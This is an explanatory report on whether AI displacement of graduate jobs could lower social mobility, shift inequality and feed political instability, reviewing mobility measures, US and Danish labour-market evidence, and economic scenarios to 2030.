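# Could AI Displacement of Professional Work Lead to Lower Social Mobility, Higher Inequality and Political Instability?

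## The proposed chain from AI to political instability

Professional work covers the jobs that normally require a degree or equivalent training, such as law, software, finance, research, medicine and management. In rich countries these jobs are the usual way for a family to move up or to hold its place. Generative AI systems, which write text and code and analyse documents, now do a growing part of the same work, and several writers argue that the consequences could reach as far as the stability of governments. Their argument has five links:

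1. AI cuts demand for professional work.
2. Mobility falls, because fewer people reach or keep the positions they expected.
3. Inequality changes, as income moves between workers and the owners of capital.
4. Discontent grows.
5. Discontent becomes political instability: mass unrest, political violence, irregular change of government or democratic decline.

The historian Peter Turchin, known for the theory that societies become unstable when too many people compete for too few elite positions, argues that AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to challenge a government, whereas earlier machines hurt workers without degrees, who had little means of organising. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.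 He expects extreme inequality and fears "public anger and perhaps even civil unrest". A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal, which draws on Turchin, warns that a collapse in elite employment could be catastrophic for the whole United States.

Skeptics dispute different links in the chain. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market in July 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk denies that frustrated graduates explain the country's turmoil. Carlos Felipe Balcazar, in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, thinks a united revolt is unlikely because AI supports some jobs while undermining others.

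### Exposure and displacement

AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the tasks, whether through layoffs or through posts that employers never fill. The two are easy to confuse. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and a few lines later he pictures a vast army of skilled young people with no employment prospects. But the 44% figure measures exposure, not how many lawyers firms will want.

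Amodei explains why jobs highly exposed to AI can survive. When early farm machines took over part of the work, farmers became more productive at the rest, and wages rose. If a machine does 90% of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Employment drops once machines do almost everything, or once customers have no use for ten times the output. He expects AI to reach that point faster than earlier machines did and in many occupations at once, so a graduate who could not find work in finance could not simply turn to consulting or law.

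People who agree on the direction of the effect can disagree widely about its size. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that Anthropic published scenarios in September 2026 at three levels of disruption, the most severe being the loss of one in five white-collar jobs in four years. A loss of one job in fifty would have much smaller effects on the later steps in the chain.

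### Mobility between generations

"Mobility falls" can mean several things, and they need not happen together. Absolute mobility is the share of people who end up better off than their parents. For income, after correcting for inflation:

absolute mobility = children with income above their parents' ÷ all children

Chetty, Grusky and colleagues (2017) estimate in *The fading American dream* that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents, compared with 50% of those born in the 1980s.

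Relative mobility is about rank: how weakly a person's place in society depends on the parents' place. Researchers give each child an income percentile among children born in the same year, give the parents a percentile among the other parents, and fit a straight line:

child's rank = a + b × parents' rank

The number b is the rank-rank slope, and a larger slope means less relative mobility. If b is zero, the parents' rank does not help predict the child's. One estimate from US tax records puts b at 0.34, which means that a child whose parents rank ten percentiles higher will, on average, rank 3.4 percentiles higher.

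An older measure, the intergenerational elasticity, fits the same line to the logarithms of income:

log(child's income) = α + β × log(parents' income)

With an elasticity (β) of 0.4, parents who earn 10% more have children who earn roughly 4% more. But β also depends on inequality. *Intergenerational mobility measures in a bivariate normal model* (Berman, 2017) shows that β equals the correlation between parents' and children's log incomes, multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the children's log incomes to the spread of the parents'. In Berman's illustration the correlation is 0.57, but β is 0.84 because the children's incomes are much more unequal than their parents' were. So if incomes become more unequal from one generation to the next, β rises even if no family changes rank. The rank-rank slope does not depend on the spread of incomes, which *Distributional Effects with Two-Sided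 Measurement Error* (2021) calls its main advantage. Testing the chain with β risks counting the same rise in inequality twice, once as inequality and once as lost mobility.

The table uses four invented families to show the difference between absolute and relative mobility. Incomes are in thousands, and rank 1 is the lowest. In the last column, every child earns 40% less than they would have without AI.

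| Family | Parents' income (rank) | Child's income without AI (rank) | Child's income with AI (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (1) | 80 (2) | 48 (2) |
| B | 60 (2) | 65 (1) | 39 (1) |
| C | 80 (3) | 120 (4) | 72 (4) |
| D | 100 (4) | 105 (3) | 63 (3) |
| Absolute mobility | | 100% | 25% |
| Rank-rank slope | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without AI, all four children earn more than their parents, but with AI only A's child does. The children rank in the same order either way, so the slope does not change, and neither does the elasticity.

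If only D's child loses a professional post and earns 50 instead of 105, absolute mobility drops to 75%, while the slope falls from 0.6 to −0.4, which counts as *more* relative mobility. Using only four families exaggerates the fall, but displacement among the children of well-off parents would also weaken the link between generations in a whole country. *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Estimation of Upward Rank Mobility Curves* (2025) points out that a slope measures the strength of that link, not the direction in which people move.

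Berman's model gives the general relation. If log incomes follow a normal distribution with the same spread s in both generations, and the average log income rises by g, then

absolute mobility = Φ( g ÷ (s × √(2(1 − β))) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Take s = 0.8 and β = 0.4. If the typical child's income is 65% above the typical parent's (g = 0.5), about 72% of children out-earn their parents. With no growth the figure is 50%, and if typical income falls by 18% it is 41%, all with the same β. Raising β to 0.6 in the growing economy lifts absolute mobility to 76%, because a child who stays close to the parents' position still gains from growth. Deutscher and Mazumder (2023), in *Measuring Intergenerational Income Mobility*, reviewed the whole family of measures and found the same separation in real data: a region can do well on absolute mobility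 and badly on relative.

These statistics also arrive late. *Intergenerational Mobility Trends and the Changing Role of Female Labor* (2023) ranks children by their average income at ages 35 to 37. A graduate who failed to find a professional job at 23 in 2026 will turn 37 in 2040 and could not appear in such a series before then.

### Mobility within a career

A lawyer who is laid off at 45 has moved down within her own career. If her son never finds a professional job, he moves down relative to his parents. Both are downward mobility, but measuring them requires different data, and surveys such as *Approaches to Measuring Economic Mobility* (Mazumder, 2020) treat them separately. To measure mobility within careers, researchers regress a person's later income on their earlier income, the same kind of regression they use for parents and children.

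*U.S. Long-Term Earnings Outcomes by Sex, Race, Ethnicity, and Place of Birth* (2021) finds a rank-rank slope of about 0.67 for American workers over ten years, compared with 0.34 to 0.4 between parents and children. Earnings rank therefore persists much more within a career than across a generation, and more for older workers than for younger ones. Falls in rank are rarer in mid-career than early on, when ranks change so much that it is harder to tell a lasting loss at 25 from a slow start.

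### Inequality of income and of wealth

Income is what a household receives in a year, and wealth is what it owns at a given moment, less its debts. Inequality in either is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). It is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean. With AI, three of the four children in the table earn less than their parents, but the Gini coefficient among the children is 0.13 with or without AI, because cutting everyone's income by 40% doesn't change the ratios between their incomes.

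AI would be unlikely to affect all incomes equally. The effect on inequality depends largely on the labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, and on how many people have high incomes from both. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, find that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for both earnings from work and income from capital, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans. If AI lowers professional pay and raises profits, people in that 3% would lose earnings but gain capital income, while well-paid employees with few shares would only lose. Income inequality could even narrow as high salaries fall towards the middle, while wealth inequality widens. The link in the chain is therefore that inequality *changes*, not that it necessarily rises.

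### The ladder of political outcomes

Commentary on AI and politics tends to run together outcomes that differ a great deal in what they demand of people.

| Outcome | What happens | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction | People tell pollsters that they are worse off or distrust the government | Nothing beyond an opinion |
| Abstention | People stop voting | Resignation |
| Radical voting | People vote for parties hostile to the established order | A party to vote for |
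| Mass protest | Crowds fill the streets, or large numbers strike | Coordination, and some risk |
| Violence | Riots, attacks, armed groups | Willingness to harm and be harmed |
| Democratic decline | Leaders weaken elections, courts or the press | Leaders who want to, and institutions too weak to stop them |

Dissatisfaction, abstention and protest voting are forms of discontent, while instability starts with mass unrest. Evidence for one stage is weak evidence for the next, because each stage requires something that the previous one does not provide. Turchin accepts this for workers without degrees, writing that they lack leaders and organisation and so have only been able to vote for populists. The stages also do not occur in a fixed order. Someone who abstains does not vote for a radical party in that election, and an elected leader can weaken the courts without any mass unrest.

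Economic losses of similar size can also have different political effects. *Structural shocks and political participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2026) compared the effects of industrial robots and Chinese imports on American local labour markets between 2000 and 2016. To separate these effects from the influence of local politics, it used data on robot adoption in five European countries and Chinese exports to other rich countries. Both shocks cut household income by similar amounts. Robots lowered turnout in presidential elections by roughly a million voters per eight-year cycle, while Chinese imports did not lower it and may have raised turnout in elections to the House of Representatives.

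*42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need a degree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes a looser inference, setting the American figure for underemployment (graduates in jobs that do not normally require a degree) beside youth protests from Kathmandu to Paris. The graduates and the protesters live in different countries, so the comparison cannot show that underemployment causes protest. Even when a society is heading for crisis, the outcome is uncertain. *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (Turchin, 2025) compares such a society to a ball rolling down a steep, narrow valley that opens out at the bottom, with exits that range from fairly mild to catastrophic.

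### What happens when the links multiply

The whole chain can be improbable even if each link is plausible. If each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that a shock passes through all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% per link it is 59%, and at 50% it is 3%. A single weak link can also make the chain unlikely, since four links at 90% and one at 20% give 13%.

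That 17% is only a guide. Multiplying is correct if each 70% already assumes that the earlier links hold, but people seldom form their opinions that way. If each 70% is a separate estimate, multiplying assumes that the links are independent, and they are not, because the speed of AI progress affects all of them. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each link has a 95% chance of holding under fast progress and a 45% chance under slow progress, the average for each link is still 70%, but the chance that all five hold is 40%. Dependence can also lower the combined probability, if a large shock frightens governments into softening its effects. Amodei argues for progressive taxation partly on this ground, and tells billionaires that without a good version they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

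AI could also lead to political change without every step in the chain occurring. The most obvious route is fear of job loss, which can arise before any jobs are lost. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Such expectations already affect what people want from government. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries, in which support for strict rules on workplace AI depended on the job scenario. Support was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. The scenario affected opinion on both the left and the right.

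However, fear of AI need not lead to radical politics. *Technology, migrants or offshoring* (Bobzien, Kalleitner and Schlögl, 2026) used two waves of an Austrian panel survey, from 2021 and 2022, with 1,112 respondents. Those who saw technology as the main threat to jobs tended to favour social policy. Those who blamed immigration tended to favour protecting the domestic labour market and supported general welfare benefits less. These findings are associations between opinions, which are on the lowest rung of the ladder.

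AI displacement could also lead to political instability without raising inequality. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would keep their job even if offered up to 120% of their salary to leave it. If work provides status and company as well as pay, a government could replace every lost salary, keep the Gini coefficient steady, and still face considerable discontent.

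In the last proposed mechanism, displacement leads to democratic decline directly, without first causing discontent. Amodei argues that democracy rests on the economy's need for the population, and that it may fail once the economy no longer needs people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea at length. It argues that states and markets have served people partly because they could not run without them, so voting and consumer choice lose their force as AI replaces human labour.

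## What has happened to professional and graduate jobs

By mid-2026, AI had not caused mass job losses in the United States. Employment kept growing, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers in their early twenties, employment has fallen in exposed occupations while rising in others. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused, and some find no sign of an AI effect in graduate unemployment.

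### Why hiring falls first

A firm that needs fewer junior analysts can dismiss some, which means paying severance and losing goodwill, or it can leave some posts unfilled when people move on. Suppose it has 100 juniors, and 25 leave or are promoted each year. If it hires 15 people instead of 25, it has 90 juniors after a year without dismissing anyone. The ten people it would otherwise have hired do not appear in any count of layoffs.

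Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, point out that firms may cut hiring before they lay off existing staff, which would mostly hurt people looking for their first job after college. New graduates also tend to do fairly standard work, as research analysts, programmers or administrative assistants.

A hiring slowdown shows up quickly in employment figures for young workers. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years, so firms have to keep recruiting to keep employment in the group steady. By contrast, employment among people in their forties can stay steady for years with little hiring.

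### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms with more than 26 million workers in total. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 so that new ADP clients would not look like bursts of hiring. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month and leans towards large firms and occupations with high AI exposure.

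The economists based their main exposure score on ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to assess whether a language model could at least halve the time each task in an occupation takes without loss of quality. Tasks that would need extra software to meet that threshold count half. The economists then ranked occupations by score and divided them into fifths.

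Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%. In the most exposed fifth it rose by about 4%, so there was no general collapse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% comes from comparing the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

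Employment in the exposed occupations, indexed to 100 in November 2022, would have reached 110 if it had kept pace. It was 89, which is 19% lower. In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers' jobs have disappeared. The calculation also assumes that, without AI, exposed occupations would have grown as fast as less exposed ones. It can count one person twice, because someone who trains as an electrician instead of becoming a junior programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group.

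Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has been much steadier. Of every 100 such workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths and 43 were in the other three. Those numbers have since changed to about 51 and 47, so the total fell only to 98. Young people already in work did not switch between exposure groups noticeably more than before, so any shift would have to come from the first jobs that people take.

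The gap comes from hiring, where rates have diverged since 2022. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Experienced workers have fared better, with employment growing by about 10% among those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Base pay has hardly diverged, but the ADP figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

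Employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people bring to its model Claude, which separates use that automates a task from use that helps a person do it. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly used Claude as an assistant, there was no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence on the mechanism.

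AI may replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complement tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but that link is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation.

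The jobs most exposed to AI only partly overlap with professional jobs. Software developers have high exposure scores, but so do bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, whose jobs seldom require a degree. Lawyers and financial managers score fairly low compared with other people who could work from home. The payroll evidence is therefore not strongest for the lawyers in Turchin's army of jobless professionals.

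### How much of the gap AI caused

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect, and several of their own checks weaken the link with AI.

Adjusting for education changes the results most. In the sample of firms that goes back to 2018, employment for 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 18 percentage points less in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation shrinks the gap to 9 points, which is only borderline significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment shrinks it from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

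The effects of AI exposure and education are hard to separate, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If the graduate job market weakened for another reason, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the smaller, education-adjusted estimate is closer to the truth. Both explanations are bad for young graduates, but only the first implies that better AI would make their prospects worse.

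Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. If the decline had only reversed the pandemic boom, it would have ended in late 2022, when relative employment was back at its 2018–2019 level, but it continued for more than three years.

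Higher interest rates are another possible explanation, since rates started rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap unchanged. But that measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three economists accept that AI cannot explain the whole decline. After adjusting for changes in each firm's overall hiring, they find that the fall among exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute at least part of the earlier fall to other causes.

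The gap is also smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, than in ADP's payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, and about 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing much better than those in less exposed ones. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of this difference. The payroll findings therefore look reasonably solid for offices but weak for hospitals, schools and government, which also employ many graduates.

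Researchers disagree most about the remote work explanation. Novices are harder to train remotely, so firms whose staff work from home might prefer experienced workers. McKinsey Quarterly reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to this. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and hiring weakens considerably after adjusting for remote work. In the ADP data, the same adjustment reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15.

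### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

Fairlie and Wu looked at whether graduates are failing to find work. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the official American unemployment rate.

They concentrated on June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, because a new class enters the job market. Comparing a summer with the previous winter would make this normal rise look like a crisis, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also thought 2026 might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to have a detectable effect on new graduates.

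The study found no significant rise in unemployment among young graduates. Their unemployment increased in June and eased in July and August, much as in earlier years. It also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, the two groups used to filter out changes in the wider economy.

The official unemployment rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it could miss graduates who have given up. Fairlie and Wu therefore added everyone who wanted a job but was not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This broader rate was nearly two points higher, but it did not increase significantly in 2026 either. They also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where more jobs can be done remotely.

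Fortune reports that Peter McCrory of Anthropic also found no relative worsening in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate. But Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that firms have slowed their hiring of younger workers in occupations exposed to AI.

### Denmark

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links Danish surveys of AI chatbot use to government records of earnings and hours worked. It compares how earnings and hours changed among workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with how they changed among those that did not. The effects were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. The same held for heavy users, early adopters, workplaces that had invested substantially in chatbots, and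 early-career jobs.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version of the work, again finds no effect on earnings or hours, although by then most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and workers reported being more productive. Firms seem to be rearranging work first. They have added tasks such as checking AI output and building AI into their systems. Some chatbot users have moved to better-paid occupations, but the paper finds too few of them to affect average earnings.

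The Danish null result for early-career jobs is hard to reconcile with the American payroll data, in which "Canaries" finds a decline in those jobs. But comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't could miss job losses. Adopters may be growing faster anyway, which would hide a loss of jobs. A firm may also stop recruiting because it expects to use AI later, and it would then count as a non-adopter. Denmark's labour market is also different, so a null result there does not rule out an effect in the United States.

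Official employment data give some support to the payroll findings. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry in these data, with fewer young people entering industries exposed to AI.

### Lesser jobs and noisy surveys

Suppose a graduate fails to become a junior analyst and works in a café instead. The main American sources would record her quite differently.

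| Source | What it measures | What it records for this graduate |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | Jobs held by young workers, by AI exposure | One fewer exposed job, and one more less exposed job if the café belongs to a firm in the sample |
| Current Population Survey | Unemployment | Nothing, because she has a job |
| New York Fed series | Underemployment among recent graduates | One more graduate in a job that does not require a degree |

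Professional hiring can therefore fall while unemployment stays steady. For example, 100 recent graduates might include 57 in professional jobs, 38 in other jobs and 5 who are unemployed. If 6 of the 57 had to take other jobs instead, professional employment would be 11% lower and unemployment would still be 5%. Underemployment would rise from 40% of employed graduates (38 of 95) to 46% (44 of 95).

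The actual rise seems to have been smaller. The New York Fed tracks graduates aged 22 to 27 and classes a job as requiring a degree if at least half the people who do it say that a degree is necessary. By this measure, underemployment has been near 40% since long before AI could have affected it, and was about 41% in early 2025. The 42% that Fortune reported in 2026 is only slightly above normal. If large numbers of young graduates had moved from professional jobs to work that doesn't require a degree, the rate should have risen more. But it includes people hired before AI was very useful, so a worsening among the newest graduates would take time to show.

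In the bank's data, unemployment among recent graduates was 5.8% in early 2025, well above the rate for all workers. Recent graduates usually had the lower rate in earlier decades, but they had lost that advantage before ChatGPT came out. AI may therefore have added to the trend, but it cannot have started it.

Survey samples can also be too small to detect modest changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran their analysis on the Current Population Survey and found the data for small groups defined by age and occupation too noisy to learn much from. If a survey reached 1,000 recent graduates and 8% were unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points in either direction. For a comparison between two such years it would be about 2.4 points, so a real increase from 7% to 8% could easily go undetected. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate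 unemployment but much weaker evidence against a modest increase. The Danish estimates, by contrast, are precise enough to exclude even small average effects on earnings and hours.

The most plausible reading of this evidence is that junior professional hiring in the United States has declined modestly, partly because of AI, but that this has not yet pushed many more graduates out of work. Whether a weaker first job harms the rest of a career matters for social mobility.

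### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* gave a larger estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should. The Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies jobs and skills, produced it with RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Fortune, 2026).

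In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They say firms are mostly holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

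The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is a gap between employment and a projected trend, not a count of lost jobs, so it depends heavily on the trend line. Over the roughly seven years from the end of 2019 to the report, a trend that rose by about 215,000 fewer jobs a year, or 0.7% of white-collar employment, would eliminate the whole shortfall. Slower growth in the number of graduates, or firms moving office work abroad, could flatten the trend that much without any AI.

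The researchers mention pandemic over-hiring and higher interest rates as possible causes. Over-hiring could account for much of the drop of 700,000, since firms that took on too many people in 2021 and 2022 would later let their numbers fall. But that correction should end when employment returns to its earlier trend, and employment is now well below it. Either something else is holding hiring down, or the earlier trend overestimates how much employment would have grown in the 2020s.

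Higher interest rates could hold employment below the path for longer, because they make firms cautious about expanding. Strong growth in the rest of the economy is evidence against this explanation, but not decisive evidence, because technology and finance firms that had relied on cheap borrowing may have suffered more than hospitals or restaurants. The start date of April 2023 also fits AI poorly, because ChatGPT was then five months old, and "Canaries", in its stricter analysis, finds a significant decline among exposed young workers only from 2024.

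In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. This pattern fits an effect of AI better than a general slowdown. However, advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, because AI makes them easy to write and firms may post jobs they have little intention of filling.

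### Projections to 2030 and beyond

Anthropic's September 2026 scenarios come from a model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios and describe them as a way to compare assumptions. In the model, AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). Displaced workers look for jobs mainly in other fields, such as nursing or construction. The size of the effect depends on how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much time it saves, how often it replaces people instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

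| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | Cognitive employment | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | GDP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Has about the same impact as the internet | Down 0.5% | Slightly lower | Up 1.6% |
| Substantial | Could do half of knowledge work, but people still do most of it without AI | Down 4% | About the same | Up 8.3% |
| Extreme | Does almost half of today's cognitive work and creates almost no new cognitive tasks for people | Down more than 20% | Down 11.5% | Up 32.4% |

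Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes an extreme scenario in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, while pay in other occupations is 34% higher than it would be without AI.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* classifies 62% of American workers, or about 100 million people, as cognitive workers. That is roughly three times the number of white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass estimate. In the substantial scenario, 2.5% of all workers lose their place in cognitive work by 2030. By then, 1.8% have moved to other occupations and 0.7% still need to move.

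One assumption does much to determine whether jobs disappear. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which means that when a task gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, but not enough to make up for the saving. If AI halves the cost of reviewing a contract, then, holding the rest of the economy constant, the number of reviews rises by a factor of

2^0.5 ≈ 1.41

Each review takes half as much work, so the total labour needed falls by about 29%. If the elasticity were 2, there would be four times as many reviews and twice as much work for reviewers. This example puts numbers on Amodei's point about farmers. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

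The model's simplifications also bias its results in both directions. It leaves out recessions, government responses and robots that could take over manual work. It assumes that displaced workers who find jobs in another field immediately earn the normal wage there, but in practice people who change occupation often lose both pay and the benefit of their experience. It gives everyone in cognitive work the same wage, so it cannot show which professionals lose most.

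Independent forecasts disagree about who is at risk. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. The report expects the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, and management to be among the growing occupations. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs, mostly office support, retail and transport. If this forecast is right, AI will harm clerks more than lawyers or managers, and the idea of a displaced elite is much less plausible. But about 85% of the growing jobs require certificates or other credentials, so even skilled workers may struggle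 to move into them.

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, estimates that if AI mainly replaces tasks, unemployment by 2032 could reach 21.2% in the information sector, 11.8% in finance and 10.7% in business services, HR Dive reports. Hiring Lab also considers scenarios in which AI makes existing workers more productive or creates new tasks for them.

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Anthropic cites a well-known study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

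### Why the data may lag behind the models

Even the newest of these employment figures reflect decisions that firms made earlier, often when AI was weaker. The payroll data stop in June 2026 and Fairlie and Wu's in August. Many graduates who started work that summer had accepted offers months before, when employers were judging older AI systems. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks companies have used AI as an excuse for job cuts, argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs they were cutting. If he is right, most of the data in this section cover a period when AI could hardly have had a large effect.

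Firms also take time to put a new model to use, because they have to buy it, check its work, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes before they find out how many juniors they need. Anton Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that even a very capable AI will not affect the economy unless people use it. The Danish evidence fits this sequence, since firms there reorganised tasks while earnings and hours stayed the same.

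A lag does not guarantee that a large effect will follow. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects seen so far are consistent with both a future in which AI changes little and the early stage of a drastic change. Their scenarios differ very little before 2027, so we cannot use figures for 2026 to distinguish between them. Payroll data do not yet show rising dismissals among experienced workers in exposed occupations. Such a rise would be much stronger evidence of drastic change than another year of slow junior hiring.

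## How social mobility has changed since the mid-twentieth century

Nearly all the evidence on social mobility concerns people who started work before generative AI existed, so it provides a baseline for judging any new fall in mobility. Trends differ by country and by measure. In the United States, children's chances of out-earning their parents fell steeply for those born after 1940, while in Norway they stayed high. Economists disagree about whether an American's income rank depends more on their parents' rank than it used to. In Britain, people change occupational class about as often as before, but fewer move up.

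### Out-earning one's parents in the United States

The fall from about 90% to 50% that Chetty and colleagues estimated refers to family income before tax, adjusted for inflation, when parents and children were each about 30. The obvious way to make this comparison is to follow the same families for two generations, but no large American dataset does so for people born in the 1940s. Chetty and colleagues instead combined three pieces of information:

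1. **Children's incomes at 30.** These came from the Current Population Survey.
2. **Parents' incomes at about the same age.** The census does not follow families, so the economists picked out adults who had a child of the right age. For children born in 1970, they used parents of babies in the 1970 census and parents of ten-year-olds in the 1980 census, among others.
3. **The copula.** This is a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, which gives the share of families at each combination of parents' percentile and child's percentile. It came from tax records on more than 10 million pairs of parents and children, with the children born in the early 1980s.

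Each cell of the table pairs a child's income percentile with a parents' income percentile, and the first two pieces determine whether the child had at least as much income as the parents. Absolute mobility is the sum of the cells where the child did.

The weak point in estimates of absolute mobility, the share of children who earn more than their parents did, is the copula, which describes how children's income ranks relate to their parents'. Nobody knows whether the copula for people born in the 1980s also held for those born in 1940. If it did, absolute mobility fell from 92% for those born in 1940 to 50% for those born in 1984. Chetty and colleagues also calculated the highest and lowest rates that any copula could produce, excluding only copulas in which children of richer parents did worse. For people born in 1940, the rate was always between 84% and 98%.

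The range for children born in 1940 is narrow because incomes grew so fast between 1940 and 1970 that the estimate depends little on how children's income ranks are matched to their parents' ranks. A child born in 1940 to parents at the 80th percentile had to reach only the 14th percentile of her own generation to earn more than they had, while a child born in 1980 to parents at the same percentile had to reach the 74th. For people born in 1984, the same method gives a range of 14% to 88%, which is too wide to be useful, but tax records for that cohort show how parents' and children's ranks were actually matched (the copula).

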